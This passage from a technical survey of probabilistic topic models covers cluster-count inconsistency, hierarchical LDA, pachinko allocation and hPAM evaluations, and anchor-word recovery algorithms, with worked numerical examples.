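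The ceiling in Miller and Harrison's proof can matter much less for documents than for single numbers, because each document contains many words. With one true component and γ = 1, the ceiling approaches 2c/(1 + 2c) for word counts. Suppose a document has ten different words that each have probability 1/100 in the right topic but about 1/10,000 in a new one. Then c is at least 10²⁰, and the ceiling is so close to one that the theorem, though it still holds, allows near-certainty about the right number of components.

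The theorem applies even less directly to trees. Its proof computes the fit of each cluster separately, whereas branches of an hLDA tree share the root topic. The tendency to split off a document still exists at every node, since every node uses the same seating rule. Its strength depends on how many words the document has below that node. A document with no words at the leaf level could open a new leaf without fitting any worse.

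Statisticians have found several ways to restore consistency, each with its own conditions. One is to put a prior on γ, as Ascolani and colleagues did for well-separated components. Under their conditions, the inferred γ shrinks slowly towards zero, which removes the tendency to split clusters. The prior weight of one additional cluster falls roughly as one over the logarithm of n, so going from a thousand data points to a million only halves it. Ascolani and colleagues also expect the number of clusters to diverge if the assumed form of the components is even slightly wrong.

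Another approach is to put a prior directly on the number of components. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) cites a 1994 proof by Nobile that this recovers the true number when the mixture is identifiable and the components have the assumed form. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied the case where the form is wrong, but mixtures of the chosen components can still approximate the data's distribution arbitrarily closely. They showed that the posterior probability of every finite number of components then goes to zero as the data grow. On gene expression data, their Gaussian mixtures seemed to settle on a number at any given sample size, but the number rose as they added data.

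This theorem does not strictly apply to documents of a fixed length over a fixed vocabulary. There are only finitely many such documents, so any distribution that mixtures of topics can approximate arbitrarily closely is itself a finite mixture. But that mixture might need an enormous number of topics, so a researcher with a real corpus would still see much the same growth.

Setting an upper limit on the number of clusters doesn't solve the problem. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* extends Miller and Harrison's result to several models with a limit above the true number, and Cai and colleagues found that when the components are misspecified, the estimate typically ends up at the limit. The first paper also proves that a procedure applied after fitting can recover the true number in correctly specified mixtures.

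A less strict approach is to ignore small clusters. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, studied n data points from K components with γ fixed. If γ is large enough, the total number of clusters grows in proportion to log n, but the share of data outside the K largest clusters shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of n. For 10,000 data points, that rate is about one per cent, ignoring slowly growing factors. Ascolani argues that the clustering is therefore close to the true one, and that the number of clusters is a peculiar way to summarise it. The proof covers smooth distributions that differ only in location, such as normals with a common variance, so it does not apply to word counts. It still suggests focusing on well-populated branches when interpreting a topic tree.

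For a corpus of ordinary size, these limits may matter less than the settings. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* makes this point about γ, and the Medline trees are stronger evidence of it for η. Whether a true number exists at all also depends on the data. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives electrical recordings from several neurons as an example where one does, since someone could in principle count the neurons. There is no similar way to independently count the themes in a set of abstracts.

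### Why "the" and "of" gather at the root

The prior also influences where words appear in the tree. The roots of the journal trees filled with function words, and the root of Chen and colleagues' web tree held the most common words in its collection. Two features of hLDA lead to this.

The first is the penalty for repeating words across topics. With η = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 10,000, the first "the" in any topic has a probability of at most 1/10,000. If "the" makes up one word in twenty, that is at least 500 times too low. The estimate improves as the topic receives more instances, but every topic that stores the word starts with this penalty. Storing "the" in the root incurs it once for all documents, while storing it in ten separate branches incurs it ten times, and the same applies to "of", "and" and other common words. As the soccer and hockey example showed, moving shared words into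 a parent can leave the expected word frequencies unchanged, so avoiding the repeated penalties can make the tree with the shared parent more probable even if it fits no better.

The second is the share of each document that the root has to account for, which was about half in the journal trees. Words that occur at a steady rate throughout the corpus suit the root best, because a word like "database" there would waste probability on every document that has nothing to do with databases.

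LDA has no topic that every document must use. A document can draw most of its words from a few topics, so each topic has to include function words. Blei and colleagues listed the top five words of ten topics chosen at random from a 50-topic LDA model of the computer science abstracts, and all ten lists contained "the".

A flat model can avoid this without becoming a tree. The usual LDA prior is symmetric, so it treats all topics as equally common. An asymmetric prior gives each topic its own Dirichlet parameter. Suppose fifty ordinary topics have parameter 0.1 and one background topic has parameter 5. The background topic's share of a document then follows a Beta(5, 5) distribution, with an average of one half, while the rest of the document usually concentrates on a few of the other fifty. The root's share in hLDA has the same distribution when m = 0.5 and π = 10. Common words can gather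 in the background topic for the same reasons as in the root, although the background topic has no child topics.

Mimno and colleagues report that trained pachinko allocation models often contain what looks like a background topic, which has high probability under every upper node. The upper nodes in these models have no words of their own and only determine which topics occur together. A researcher can also build a background topic into the model by requiring some of each document's words to come from it.

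### Common words and general concepts

A root full of function words is useful because it leaves the lower topics easier to read. But "the" is not a more general concept than "database" in the way that sports is more general than soccer. Blei and colleagues do not define abstraction formally, and rely instead on a statistical procedure that reflects how a corpus uses its words. This procedure tends to place words that are used steadily across documents at the root.

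Removing stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") beforehand would hide this without changing it. Blei and colleagues call this a reasonable ad hoc fix for English, but note that it doesn't work for data such as images, where nobody has a list of the equivalent items. Without stop words, the root would still be assigned its share of the words. In computer science abstracts, these would probably be words like "problem" and "algorithm", placed there by the same mechanism that had put "the" there. A reader might then label the root "computer science" and see a general concept at the top of the tree.

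This also happens at the lower nodes. "Team" rises to a sports topic because soccer and hockey articles both use it, and a stock phrase of sports reporters would rise for the same reason. Because the documents in this branch share a subject, the words they use widely are mostly the ones with general meanings. The documents under the root of a mixed collection may not share a subject, and the words they have in common are mostly grammatical.

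## Pachinko allocation: a network of shared topics instead of a tree

hLDA confines each document to one path through the topic tree. A document can therefore combine computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics if these topics lie one below another, but it can't combine robotics and language processing if they are siblings. Li and McCallum (2006), in *Pachinko Allocation*, use this example to argue for a model in which each word takes its own path. Nested hierarchical Dirichlet processes also allow this within a tree, whereas pachinko allocation arranges topics in a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops, so a topic can have several parents. The name comes from a Japanese game in which metal balls bounce down through pins into bins.

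### Super-topics and co-occurrence

The standard version has four levels: a root, super-topics, sub-topics and words. It generates a corpus as follows:

1. For the whole corpus, draw a word distribution for each sub-topic. These are topics in the ordinary sense.
2. For each document, draw proportions over the super-topics from the root's Dirichlet distribution.
3. For each super-topic, draw the document's proportions over the sub-topics from that super-topic's own Dirichlet distribution.
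4. For each word position, pick a super-topic, then a sub-topic according to that super-topic's proportions, then a word from the sub-topic.

Every super-topic links to every sub-topic, and the fitted Dirichlet parameters indicate which links matter. Li and McCallum (2008) note in a longer paper of the same name that each super-topic is in effect a separate LDA model over a shared set of topics.

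Let θᵢ be a document's share of super-topic i, θᵢⱼ the share of sub-topic j within it, and φⱼ(w) the probability of word w in sub-topic j. Then

$$P(w\mid d)=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i\theta_i\,\theta_{ij}\Big)\,\varphi_j(w).$$

The inner sum is the document's total share of sub-topic j. In the notation Ω = AW, super-topics affect only how the columns of W vary between documents and do not change A, so they need no words of their own.

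Li and McCallum illustrate this with four topics: cooking, health, insurance and drugs. One super-topic covers cooking and health, and another covers health, insurance and drugs. Suppose half the documents use the first, half use the second, and each document divides its words evenly among the topics it covers. Insurance and drugs then each average 1/6 of a document. The product of their shares averages 1/18, twice the 1/36 that independent shares would give. LDA can't reproduce this positive correlation, because any two shares drawn from a single Dirichlet distribution are negatively correlated.

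A node that produces no words can still be impossible to detect. Wang and Bouguila (2026), in *Vectorized Bayesian Inference for Latent Dirichlet-Tree Allocation*, study a related model in which the nodes above the topics form a fixed tree. In their formula for the density of the topic proportions, each node s between the root and the topics contributes the factor

$$\Theta_s^{\,a_s-\sum_t b_t},$$

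where Θₛ is the total share of the topics below s, aₛ is the Dirichlet parameter on the link into s, and the bₜ are the parameters on the links out of it. If aₛ equals the sum of the bₜ, the factor is 1. For example, let the root have parameters 2 for sports and 1 for finance, and let sports have 1 each for soccer and hockey. The documents are then distributed exactly as in flat LDA with a parameter of 1 for each of the three topics, so no amount of text could reveal the sports node. With 10 each for soccer and hockey, their shares become positively correlated, and the node has a detectable effect.

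Li and McCallum fit the four-level model with Gibbs sampling, redrawing each word's super-topic and sub-topic together. With 50 super-topics and 100 sub-topics, each word has 5,000 possible pairs. Srivastava and Sutton (2018), in *Variational Inference In Pachinko Allocation Machines*, instead train a neural network to estimate a document's proportions directly. On a collection of newsgroup postings, this cut the fitting time from 594 minutes to 11 and produced slightly more coherent topics. Adding another layer above the super-topics did not improve coherence on that collection.

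Li and McCallum tested prediction on 1,647 abstracts from NIPS, a machine learning conference, holding out a quarter of them. LDA did best with 40 topics, needing 11.43 bits to encode a held-out word, and pachinko allocation did best with 160 sub-topics, needing 11.29. The correlated topic model, which stores a correlation for every pair of topics and has no super-topics, needed 11.31. Most of the gain over LDA therefore seems to come from modelling correlations between topics rather than from the network.

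### Machine learning as a shared topic

Mimno and colleagues base their case against trees on three subfields of artificial intelligence. Computer vision and language processing both use machine learning, but some papers cover only one of the three subjects. One possible tree puts vision and language below machine learning. A vision paper about camera geometry then has to pass through an irrelevant machine learning topic. Another tree makes the three subjects siblings. A vision paper that trains a classifier then can't reach the machine learning topic from the vision branch, so words like "training" and "classifier" have to be repeated in the vision topic, and again in the language topic.

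The number of copies grows quickly when subjects and methods combine freely. Ten subjects and four methods need 14 topics in a network. A tree with one path per document needs 50 if each subject has its own copy of every method below it, or 44 if the methods are on top. Each copy also has fewer words for estimating its distribution, and the prior penalizes storing the same words again.

Medical librarians face a similar problem with Medical Subject Headings, the vocabulary they use to index Medline. According to the National Library of Medicine's *MeSH Tree Structures*, a heading can appear in as many places in the hierarchy as is appropriate. The library's *Medical Subject Headings* gives 27,149 headings in 55,611 positions for the 2014 edition, or about two positions per heading. Since a heading is the same in every position, the headings form a network, although they are printed as trees.

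### Words at every level

Four-level pachinko allocation has shared topics, but the levels above them have no word distributions for general vocabulary. Mimno and colleagues combined it with hLDA, in which every node has a word distribution, and tried two versions of the result, hierarchical pachinko allocation (hPAM).

For each word, model 1 draws a super-topic and a sub-topic, then a level that determines whether the word comes from the root, the super-topic or the sub-topic. The level probabilities depend on the pair of super-topic and sub-topic and are the same in all documents.

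In model 2, a word can stop on the way down, either at the root or at a super-topic, because the Dirichlet distribution at each has an extra entry for stopping there. Suppose a paper's root proportions are 0.3 for stopping, 0.6 for vision and 0.1 for language, and its vision proportions are 0.5 for stopping and 0.5 for machine learning. On average, 30 per cent of its words come from the root, 30 per cent from the vision topic and 30 per cent from machine learning by way of vision. The other 10 per cent pass through language.

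The versions differ in the evidence they use to separate a parent's vocabulary from a child's. In model 1, every document that uses only vision and machine learning has the same expected blend of root, vision and machine learning words. The model can separate these vocabularies only by comparing such documents with those that use other pairs, such as language and machine learning. In model 2, the blend also varies between documents that use the same pair, which provides additional evidence.

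Model 2, fitted to the Medline abstracts with 10 super-topics and 20 sub-topics, produced shared sub-topics, as Mimno and colleagues had predicted. A sub-topic with the top words "results", "study" and "specific" was prominent under both a virology super-topic and one about blood cells. Other shared sub-topics distinguished studies of patients from studies of rats. A leukaemia sub-topic was prominent under only one super-topic. In newsgroup postings, model 1 produced a sub-topic with "agree", "reason" and "matter" that appeared in discussions of Christianity, cryptography and Middle Eastern politics. This vocabulary of argument isn't common enough in the whole collection to belong at the root, and in a tree these three subjects would need a common parent to share it.

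### Held-out words and journal labels

Mimno and colleagues compared the models on the abstracts from the 11 Medline journals by two measures. One was the log-likelihood of held-out abstracts. The other was the mutual information between the super-topic T of a word and the journal J in which it appeared,

$$I(T;J)=\sum_{t,j}P(t,j)\log\frac{P(t,j)}{P(t)P(j)}.$$

This is zero if knowing the super-topic doesn't help predict the journal. For 11 equally common journals, it can reach 2.40 with natural logarithms. The models were fitted without the journal labels. For hLDA, every word of a document counted towards the second-level topic on the document's path.

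hLDA scored 0.26. The paper's table gives values from 1.03 to 1.37 for hPAM model 1, whereas its text states a range of 1.35 to 1.54. The table has another problem, since its three rows for ten sub-topics are identical to those for model 2 in every digit. Their other figures fit the trend for model 2 much better, so they probably belong there. Without them, model 1 ranges from 1.23 to 1.37, which is still about five times hLDA's score.

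Mimno and colleagues attribute hLDA's low score to its dependence on finding a good tree. That is plausible given hLDA's trouble with local optima. But hPAM both lets sub-topics have several parents and lets one document use several branches, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Testing a tree that let documents use several branches but gave each sub-topic only one parent would have shown how much sharing sub-topics contributed.

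The results for 30 super-topics show how differently the two measures can rank models. (Log-likelihoods closer to zero are better, and hLDA's was −441,167.)

| Sub-topics | Model 1: log-likelihood | Model 1: journal information | Model 2: log-likelihood | Model 2: journal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −440,510 | 1.35 | −436,311 | 0.76 |
| 40 | −439,570 | 1.37 | −437,855 | 0.29 |
| 60 | −439,072 | 1.36 | −438,353 | 0.18 |
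| 80 | −439,229 | 1.35 | −438,038 | 0.16 |
| 100 | −438,748 | 1.36 | −438,752 | 0.20 |

With 100 sub-topics, the two versions predict held-out abstracts almost equally well, but model 1's super-topics carry nearly seven times as much information about the journal. With 20 to 80 sub-topics, model 2 predicts better, although its super-topics carry less information about the journals. Someone choosing by likelihood would therefore pick model 2, whose top level is, in most of these rows, about as unrelated to the journals as hLDA's.

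Likelihood depends only on how probable the model makes each document's words, and Arora and colleagues showed that pachinko networks with different parameters can generate the same distribution of topic proportions. A good likelihood is therefore evidence that the model describes this distribution well, but much weaker evidence that the fitted network has the right parents.

The journal test can reveal a poor top level. The super-topics of the four-level model, which has no words above the sub-topics, were almost independent of the journal. But a good result isn't evidence of a hierarchy, because any topics that follow the subject matter will help to predict the journal. Flat LDA has no levels, and its best result was about as good as that of hPAM with few super-topics.

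The likelihoods are also uncertain. To estimate them, Mimno and colleagues drew 1,000 random topic mixtures from each fitted model and averaged the probabilities that these gave to a held-out abstract. Wallach, Murray, Mimno and colleagues later tested this estimator on LDA in *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* (2009). Few random mixtures resemble any particular document, so the estimates were usually far too low. The estimator also understated the damage when the researchers corrupted the topics, but reacted strongly when they corrupted the average topic proportions. Super-topics change the distribution of those proportions, so the estimator may misstate their benefit. Nobody measured the error for hPAM, but its main reported improvement over hLDA was only 1.1 per cent.

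Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach*, examined likelihood on collections that people had labelled, two with a single level of categories and two with a two-level hierarchy. They found that they could not tell from hPAM's log-likelihood whether a collection was hierarchical, and that it fluctuated too much to help choose the number of topics.

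### Choosing the size of the network

In pachinko allocation and hPAM, the researcher sets the number of topics at each level. *Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation* (Li, Blei and McCallum, 2012, first presented in 2007) infers the numbers of super-topics and sub-topics with an extended Chinese restaurant process. Each document is a restaurant and each word is a customer. The customer chooses an entrance, which leads to a section, and then a table in that section, which determines the dish. Sections represent super-topics and dishes represent sub-topics, and all restaurants share the same sections and dishes. Because the customers are words, rather than whole documents as in hLDA, one document can use many super-topics.

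Li and colleagues tested the method on four artificial corpora, each with 100 documents of 200 words. They matched each true topic to one inferred topic and counted the words assigned to the correct topic.

| Vocabulary | True super-topics | True sub-topics | Super-topic accuracy | Sub-topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 2 | 4 | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 25 words | 3 | 7 | 82.0% | 97.7% |
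| 100 words | 3 | 7 | 99.4% | 95.9% |
| 100 words | 4 | 10 | 96.1% | 96.7% |

The model recovered the sub-topics well every time. Its usual error was to split a super-topic, and in the second corpus it split one into three. Dirichlet process mixtures similarly produce extra clusters, although here Li and colleagues inferred the parameters that control the creation of new sections and dishes.

On postings from five computing newsgroups, the method found an average of 67 super-topics and 173 sub-topics. It predicted held-out postings significantly better than hLDA, but Li and colleagues may have put hLDA at a disadvantage by running it with η = 0.01, the value that had produced more than 300 leaves on Medline. The inferred network predicted held-out postings no better than fixed networks with 200 sub-topics and either 20 or 50 super-topics. If 20, 50 and 67 super-topics predict equally well,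 the inferred 67 is weak evidence of how many broad themes the newsgroups contain.

Too many topics can also remove the hierarchy without any obvious sign. Mimno and colleagues found that as they increased the number of topics in hPAM, most words went to the super-topics and only a few sub-topics received many. Many of the other sub-topics effectively had no parents. The model was then close to flat LDA, with the super-topics as its topics. They consider this a safe failure because the topics remain usable, and they suggest checking how many words each sub-topic receives.

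But it doesn't easily explain why model 2 lost its journal information, since flat LDA kept it. Another possibility is that model 2's sub-topics held the subject matter and its super-topics became interchangeable routes to them, much as in the four-level model. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

Koltcov and colleagues had similar difficulty with the lower level. They chose the number of topics by minimising an entropy calculated from the word probabilities. On the hierarchical collections, this gave a number of hPAM super-topics within four of the number of top-level human categories, which was only six or seven. For the sub-topics, the entropy fluctuated too much to give a reliable number.

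In theory, too, the topics are easier to recover than the links above them. *Learning Topic Models and Latent Bayesian Networks Under Expansion Constraints* (Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues, 2012) proves that if the topics' vocabularies differ enough, the frequencies of word pairs within documents identify the topics, for almost any pattern of correlation between topics. Its proof for the links also requires each topic's share to be a weighted sum of its parents' shares plus independent noise. Pachinko allocation multiplies random proportions at each level instead, so the result for links doesn't cover it.

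## Anchor words: topics recovered with a guarantee

The anchor-word condition comes from image analysis. Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* proves that two conditions are enough for a nonnegative factorization like Ω = AW to find the real parts of a set of pictures. The first, separability, requires each part in each of its positions to have a pixel that is lit only by that part in that position. The second requires the set to contain every combination of positions.

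They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. A standard program recovered all 16 limb positions, but several contained traces of the torso. The torso appears in every drawing, which violates the conditions. A general topic that accompanies all its special cases can cause similar contamination.

In text, words correspond to pixels and topics to parts. Arora and colleagues kept separability but replaced the second condition with a much weaker one, that topic proportions vary enough between documents. Donoho and Stodden's data allowed only one factorization. Under the weaker condition, the data may allow others, such as the earlier blends of soccer and hockey, but only one has an anchor word for every topic, so assuming separability rules out the rest.

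Separability also makes a fast algorithm possible. Finding the topics with the highest likelihood is still NP-hard even if they are known to have anchor words, but Arora and colleagues assume that the model generated the documents, so they don't need to find the best fit to arbitrary documents.

### The corners of the co-occurrence matrix

A 300-word article gives a very noisy estimate of its column of Ω when the vocabulary has 15,000 words. Averages over many articles are much more reliable. The algorithm therefore works with a matrix Q of word pairs (unrelated to the Q that blended topics in the first example). Its entry Qᵢⱼ is the probability that two words from different positions in the same document are i and j, in that order. In the earlier notation,

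$$Q = A R A^{\mathsf T},$$

where the entry of R for topics k and l is the probability that the first word comes from topic k and the second from topic l.

Dividing each row of Q by its sum gives the probabilities of the second word once the first is known. If the first word is an anchor word for soccer, its topic must be soccer, so its row shows which words accompany soccer words. Any other word may come from several topics. Writing Q̄ᵢ for the normalized row of word i and sₖ for the anchor word of topic k,

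$$\bar Q_i=\sum_k P(\text{topic } k\mid \text{word } i)\;\bar Q_{s_k}.$$

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so every row is a weighted average of the anchor rows. The rows therefore lie in a simplex with the anchor rows at its corners. The simplex is a line segment for two topics and a triangle for three. This argument relies on the bag-of-words assumption that, once the topic of the first word is known, the identity of that word doesn't help predict the second.

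### The algorithm on four words

*A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* turns this geometry into four steps:

1. Build Q by counting the word pairs in each document and averaging over documents. Pairing a position with itself would inflate the diagonal, so the count leaves those pairs out.
2. Select anchors greedily. Take the normalized row farthest from the origin, then the row farthest from the line through the origin and the first, then the row farthest from the plane through the origin and the first two, and so on. A second pass reconsiders each choice given the others.
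3. Write every other row as a weighted average of the anchor rows, as closely as possible.
4. Use Bayes' rule to turn the weights into topics.

Suppose the vocabulary is "pitch", "puck", "goal" and "team", and 1,000 word pairs match their expected frequencies exactly.

| First word | pitch | puck | goal | team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pitch | 64 | 16 | 72 | 48 | 200 |
| puck | 16 | 64 | 48 | 72 | 200 |
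| goal | 72 | 48 | 96 | 84 | 300 |
| team | 48 | 72 | 84 | 96 | 300 |

The normalized row for "pitch" is (0.32, 0.08, 0.36, 0.24), and the row for "puck" is (0.08, 0.32, 0.24, 0.36). Both have length 0.54, while the rows for "team" and "goal" have length 0.51. If the algorithm takes "pitch" first, it then measures how far each remaining row is from the line through the origin and the "pitch" row. The distances are 0.36 for "puck", 0.24 for "team" and 0.12 for "goal", so "puck" becomes the second anchor.

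The row for "goal" is (0.24, 0.16, 0.32, 0.28), which is two-thirds of the "pitch" row plus one-third of the "puck" row. An occurrence of "goal" therefore comes from soccer with probability 2/3, and an occurrence of "team" does with probability 1/3. Bayes' rule multiplies these probabilities by the word frequencies and rescales the products to sum to one.

| Word | Frequency | P(soccer given word) | Product | Soccer topic | Hockey topic |
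|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pitch | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| puck | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| goal | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| team | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The soccer topic differs from its anchor's row, which gives "puck" a probability of 0.08 because documents about soccer often contain some hockey. The last two steps remove this mixture. Q and the topics then determine R. The entry of Q for "pitch" and "puck" is 0.016, which must equal 0.4 × 0.4 times the entry of R for soccer and hockey, so the R entry is 0.1. The entry of R for soccer with itself is 0.4. Two words from the same document therefore share a topic 80 per cent of the time.

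### The guarantee, and what correlation costs

For their original algorithm, Arora and colleagues proved that every entry of A comes within ε of the truth, with high probability, if the number of documents is at least of the order of

$$\max\left\{\frac{a^4K^6\log V}{\varepsilon^2p^6\gamma^2N},\;\frac{a^2K^4\log K}{\gamma^2}\right\}.$$

Here K is the number of topics, V is the size of the vocabulary and N is the number of words per document. Each topic needs an anchor word with probability at least p, and a is the ratio between the average shares of the most and least common topics. γ measures how well conditioned R is, meaning how far any one topic's co-occurrences are from being a combination of the other topics' co-occurrences.

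The bound is far too large to use for deciding how much text to collect. With 100 topics and anchor words of probability 0.01, K⁶/p⁶ alone is 10²⁴. The theorem matters because it gave the first guarantee, for documents that mix topics, that the requirement grows polynomially in every quantity. The practical version's bound has K³ in place of K⁶, but its dependence on γ is worse, up to 1/γ⁶. Bing, Bunea and Wegkamp (2018), in *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models*, calculated that both error bounds exceed the best achievable rate by a factor of at least order V^1.5.

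In the four-word example, γ is 0.6, and the two anchor rows are 0.6 times as far apart as the topics. If every document were half soccer and half hockey, γ would be zero and all four rows would be identical, so more text would not help distinguish the topics. Topics may be correlated in any pattern that leaves R invertible.

The method works for pachinko allocation, as Arora and colleagues state, although they prove a lower bound on γ only for LDA. With finite Dirichlet parameters, a document's sub-topic shares can take any combination of values, so R is invertible. The method then needs only an anchor word for each sub-topic.

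In a strong hierarchy, the correlation that reveals a parent topic also makes its sub-topics harder to separate. In the earlier Dirichlet tree example, raising the soccer and hockey parameters from 1 to 10 made the sports node detectable, but it also moved the soccer and hockey anchor rows seven times closer together. Since sampling noise shrinks as the square root of the number of documents, telling them apart takes about 49 times as many documents.

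### Tests with known topics

*A Practical Algorithm* used Gibbs sampling to fit 100 topics to each of two collections, 295,000 *New York Times* articles and 1,100 NIPS abstracts. It then tested the algorithms on artificial documents generated from those topics, so the correct topics were known. The 2012 algorithm did poorly on realistic amounts of data, partly because it inverts a matrix and can return negative probabilities. On the artificial newspaper articles, the new algorithm was less accurate than Gibbs sampling for small corpora and more accurate for large ones. It was also much faster. On the artificial abstracts, its running time rose only from 33 to 50 seconds as the corpus grew, while the time for Gibbs sampling grew in proportion to the corpus.

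The researchers also gave the algorithm the exact Q, which is equivalent to giving it infinitely many documents. Some error remained, so the fitted topics did not all have perfect anchor words. When the researchers added an invented anchor word to each topic, as probable as that topic's most common word, the error fell almost to zero, which showed that missing anchors had caused nearly all of it.

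In another test, they divided the newspaper topics into ten groups and made the topics within each group positively correlated. On finite corpora, errors rose as the correlation got stronger. With the exact Q, correlation did not change the error, as the theory predicts.

On the real collections, Gibbs sampling predicted held-out documents slightly better than the anchor-word algorithm did. The anchor-word topics were more coherent, meaning their top words appeared together in more documents, but different topics shared more of these words.

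### Do real topics have anchor words?

Arora and colleagues wrote that separability had been observed in topics fitted to various kinds of data, but their source was a personal communication from David Blei. Ke and colleagues suggest "gunshot" and "Nasdaq" as anchor words for crime and finance in Associated Press articles. Whether a word is an anchor depends on how fine the topics are. If a model had separate topics for technology companies, mergers and stock markets, "Nasdaq" would probably appear in all of them.

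*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (2015) gives a more general argument. If topics are independent random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, they become approximately separable as the vocabulary grows sufficiently faster than the number of topics. With thousands of words and only a hundred topics, most topics would then have at least one word that hardly appears in the others. But real topics are not independent draws. Chen, He and colleagues object that they are often correlated and share keywords. Fitted topics are also imperfect evidence of separability, because a sparse prior favors topics with few words and so may create near-anchors. Even with that advantage, the topics fitted to the newspaper and NIPS collections failed the exact-Q test.

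Approximate anchors may be good enough. Arora and colleagues proved that if Q is exact and the chosen words deviate from true anchors by a small total amount ε, the error in each topic is at most 6ε. A larger deviation can make the algorithm assign some occurrences of a word to the wrong topic. Suppose hockey articles also use "pitch", so that the hockey topic gives it probability 0.1 and "team" 0.3 instead of 0.4. "Pitch" is still the most soccer-specific word, so the algorithm still selects it as an anchor and attributes every occurrence to the soccer topic.

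| Word | True soccer | Recovered soccer | True hockey | Recovered hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pitch | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| puck | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| goal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| team | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The algorithm recovers the soccer topic exactly, even though its anchor is impure, and all the error is in the hockey topic. Someone who checked only whether each anchor suited its own topic would miss this.

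### Rare words as false anchors

The greedy step selects extreme rows, and rare words have extreme rows by chance. Suppose the misspelling "pich" occurs once, in a two-word document with "goal". Its normalized row has a 1 for "goal" and zeros elsewhere. This row has length 1, compared with 0.54 for "pitch", so the misspelling becomes the first anchor.

The 100 anchor-word topics from the *New York Times* include some that look like milder cases. One has the top words "dog", "jump", "show", "quick", "brown" and "fox", apparently from the typing-practice sentence that contains every letter. Four others consist mostly of Spanish words, and all four have the same closest topic from Gibbs sampling. The greedy step selects for words that occur together and apart from everything else, as these do, but the five topics hardly correspond to five themes of the newspaper.

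The usual precaution is to drop words that appear in few documents, but the words most specific to a topic are often rare, so a strict cutoff also removes real anchors. *Robust Spectral Inference for Joint Stochastic Matrix Factorization* (2016) instead corrects Q to meet the conditions an exact Q would satisfy, then selects anchors. The corrected matrix yields better corners, and the method performs as well as probabilistic inference even on small, noisy collections.

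### Doing without anchor words

Chen, He and colleagues put their condition on the documents instead of the words. They prove that the corners of the smallest enclosing shape are the true topics if the topics are linearly independent and the documents are "sufficiently scattered". With three topics, each document's topic proportions are a point in a triangle whose corners are pure topics. To be sufficiently scattered, the documents must mainly span a region that contains the triangle's inscribed circle. A second requirement ensures that no other triangle of the same size would fit.

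Six documents can be enough, two on each side of the triangle, each less than a third of the way from a corner. One might be 80 per cent soccer and 20 per cent hockey. None has to be pure, and no topic needs an anchor word. With only two topics, though, the condition requires a pure document for each, which is why the smallest-shape rule returned blends in the soccer and hockey example.

The researchers tested the condition on artificial documents of about 2,000 words each, with three topics. Six well-placed documents were enough to recover the topics accurately, but a thousand documents near the centre of the triangle or near one corner were not.

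The weaker condition has a high statistical price. For d documents of n words, the known error bounds are, up to constants,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nd}}\ \text{ with anchor words},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\log\max(n,d)}{n}}\ \text{ without them}.$$

For 10,000 documents of 300 words, these bounds are about 0.0006 with anchor words and 0.18 without them. With anchor words, the main task is finding the flat surface that contains all the topics, and every document helps to locate it. The surface ends where some word probabilities reach zero, and the topics are its corners. Without anchor words, one has to find the edge of a cloud of noisy points, and more points help very little. Even on a line, with Gaussian noise of known size, the best possible error shrinks only as one over the square root of log d, where d is the number of points. Nobody has shown whether the bound for topic models can be improved.

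Ge and Zou (2015), in *Intersecting Faces*, also relaxed the anchor-word assumption by introducing subset separability, which matters most for nested topics. Anandkumar, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, used the frequencies of word triples to recover LDA without anchor words. But *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) points out that many anchor-based methods have no obvious extension to weaker conditions. *Efficient Topic Model Estimation under Heavy-Tailed Document Lengths* (2026) still lists anchor words among the standard assumptions.

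### An unknown number of topics

The greedy algorithm also needs K as an input. In the four-word example, the first two anchors account for every row exactly, so if K were set to 3, the algorithm would choose whichever word had the largest sampling error as the third anchor. Bing and colleagues found that the practical algorithm is very sensitive to a wrong K. *Dirichlet moment tensors and the correspondence between admixture and mixture* (2025) proves a bound on the error in anchor-word topics when K is right, but not when K is too large, and suggests that the latter case needs further conditions.

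Bing and colleagues infer K from the data. Their method divides each entry of Q by the frequencies of both words, then compares the largest values in each row. In the example, the largest value for "goal" is 1.2, with "pitch". But the value for "pitch" with itself is 1.6, so "goal" can't be an anchor. "Pitch" and "puck" each have their largest value with themselves, which makes them anchors for two separate topics. The method can also find several anchors per topic. It also assumes that each topic co-occurs with itself more strongly than with any other, after adjusting for how common the topics are. Under this additional assumption, it recovers K with high probability, and under further conditions its error shrinks at the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

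*Using SVD for Topic Modeling* (2017) assumes K is known but finds a less noisy simplex. It reduces the table of word frequencies to its K main directions of variation, and the anchor words are again at the corners of the simplex. *Poisson-Process Topic Model for Integrating Knowledge from Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) uses this method as one step in a model of word embeddings, and describes the method's rate as already optimal.

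### Anchors as a constraint

Phelan and Campbell (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse*, remove stop words, apply the same greedy procedure to the raw counts, and then require each selected word to belong to only one topic. They do not assume that real anchor words exist. Because the counts are not normalized, the procedure tends to select frequent words and is less likely to pick misspellings. Once the anchors are fixed, the rest of the factorization has a single best solution that standard methods can find.

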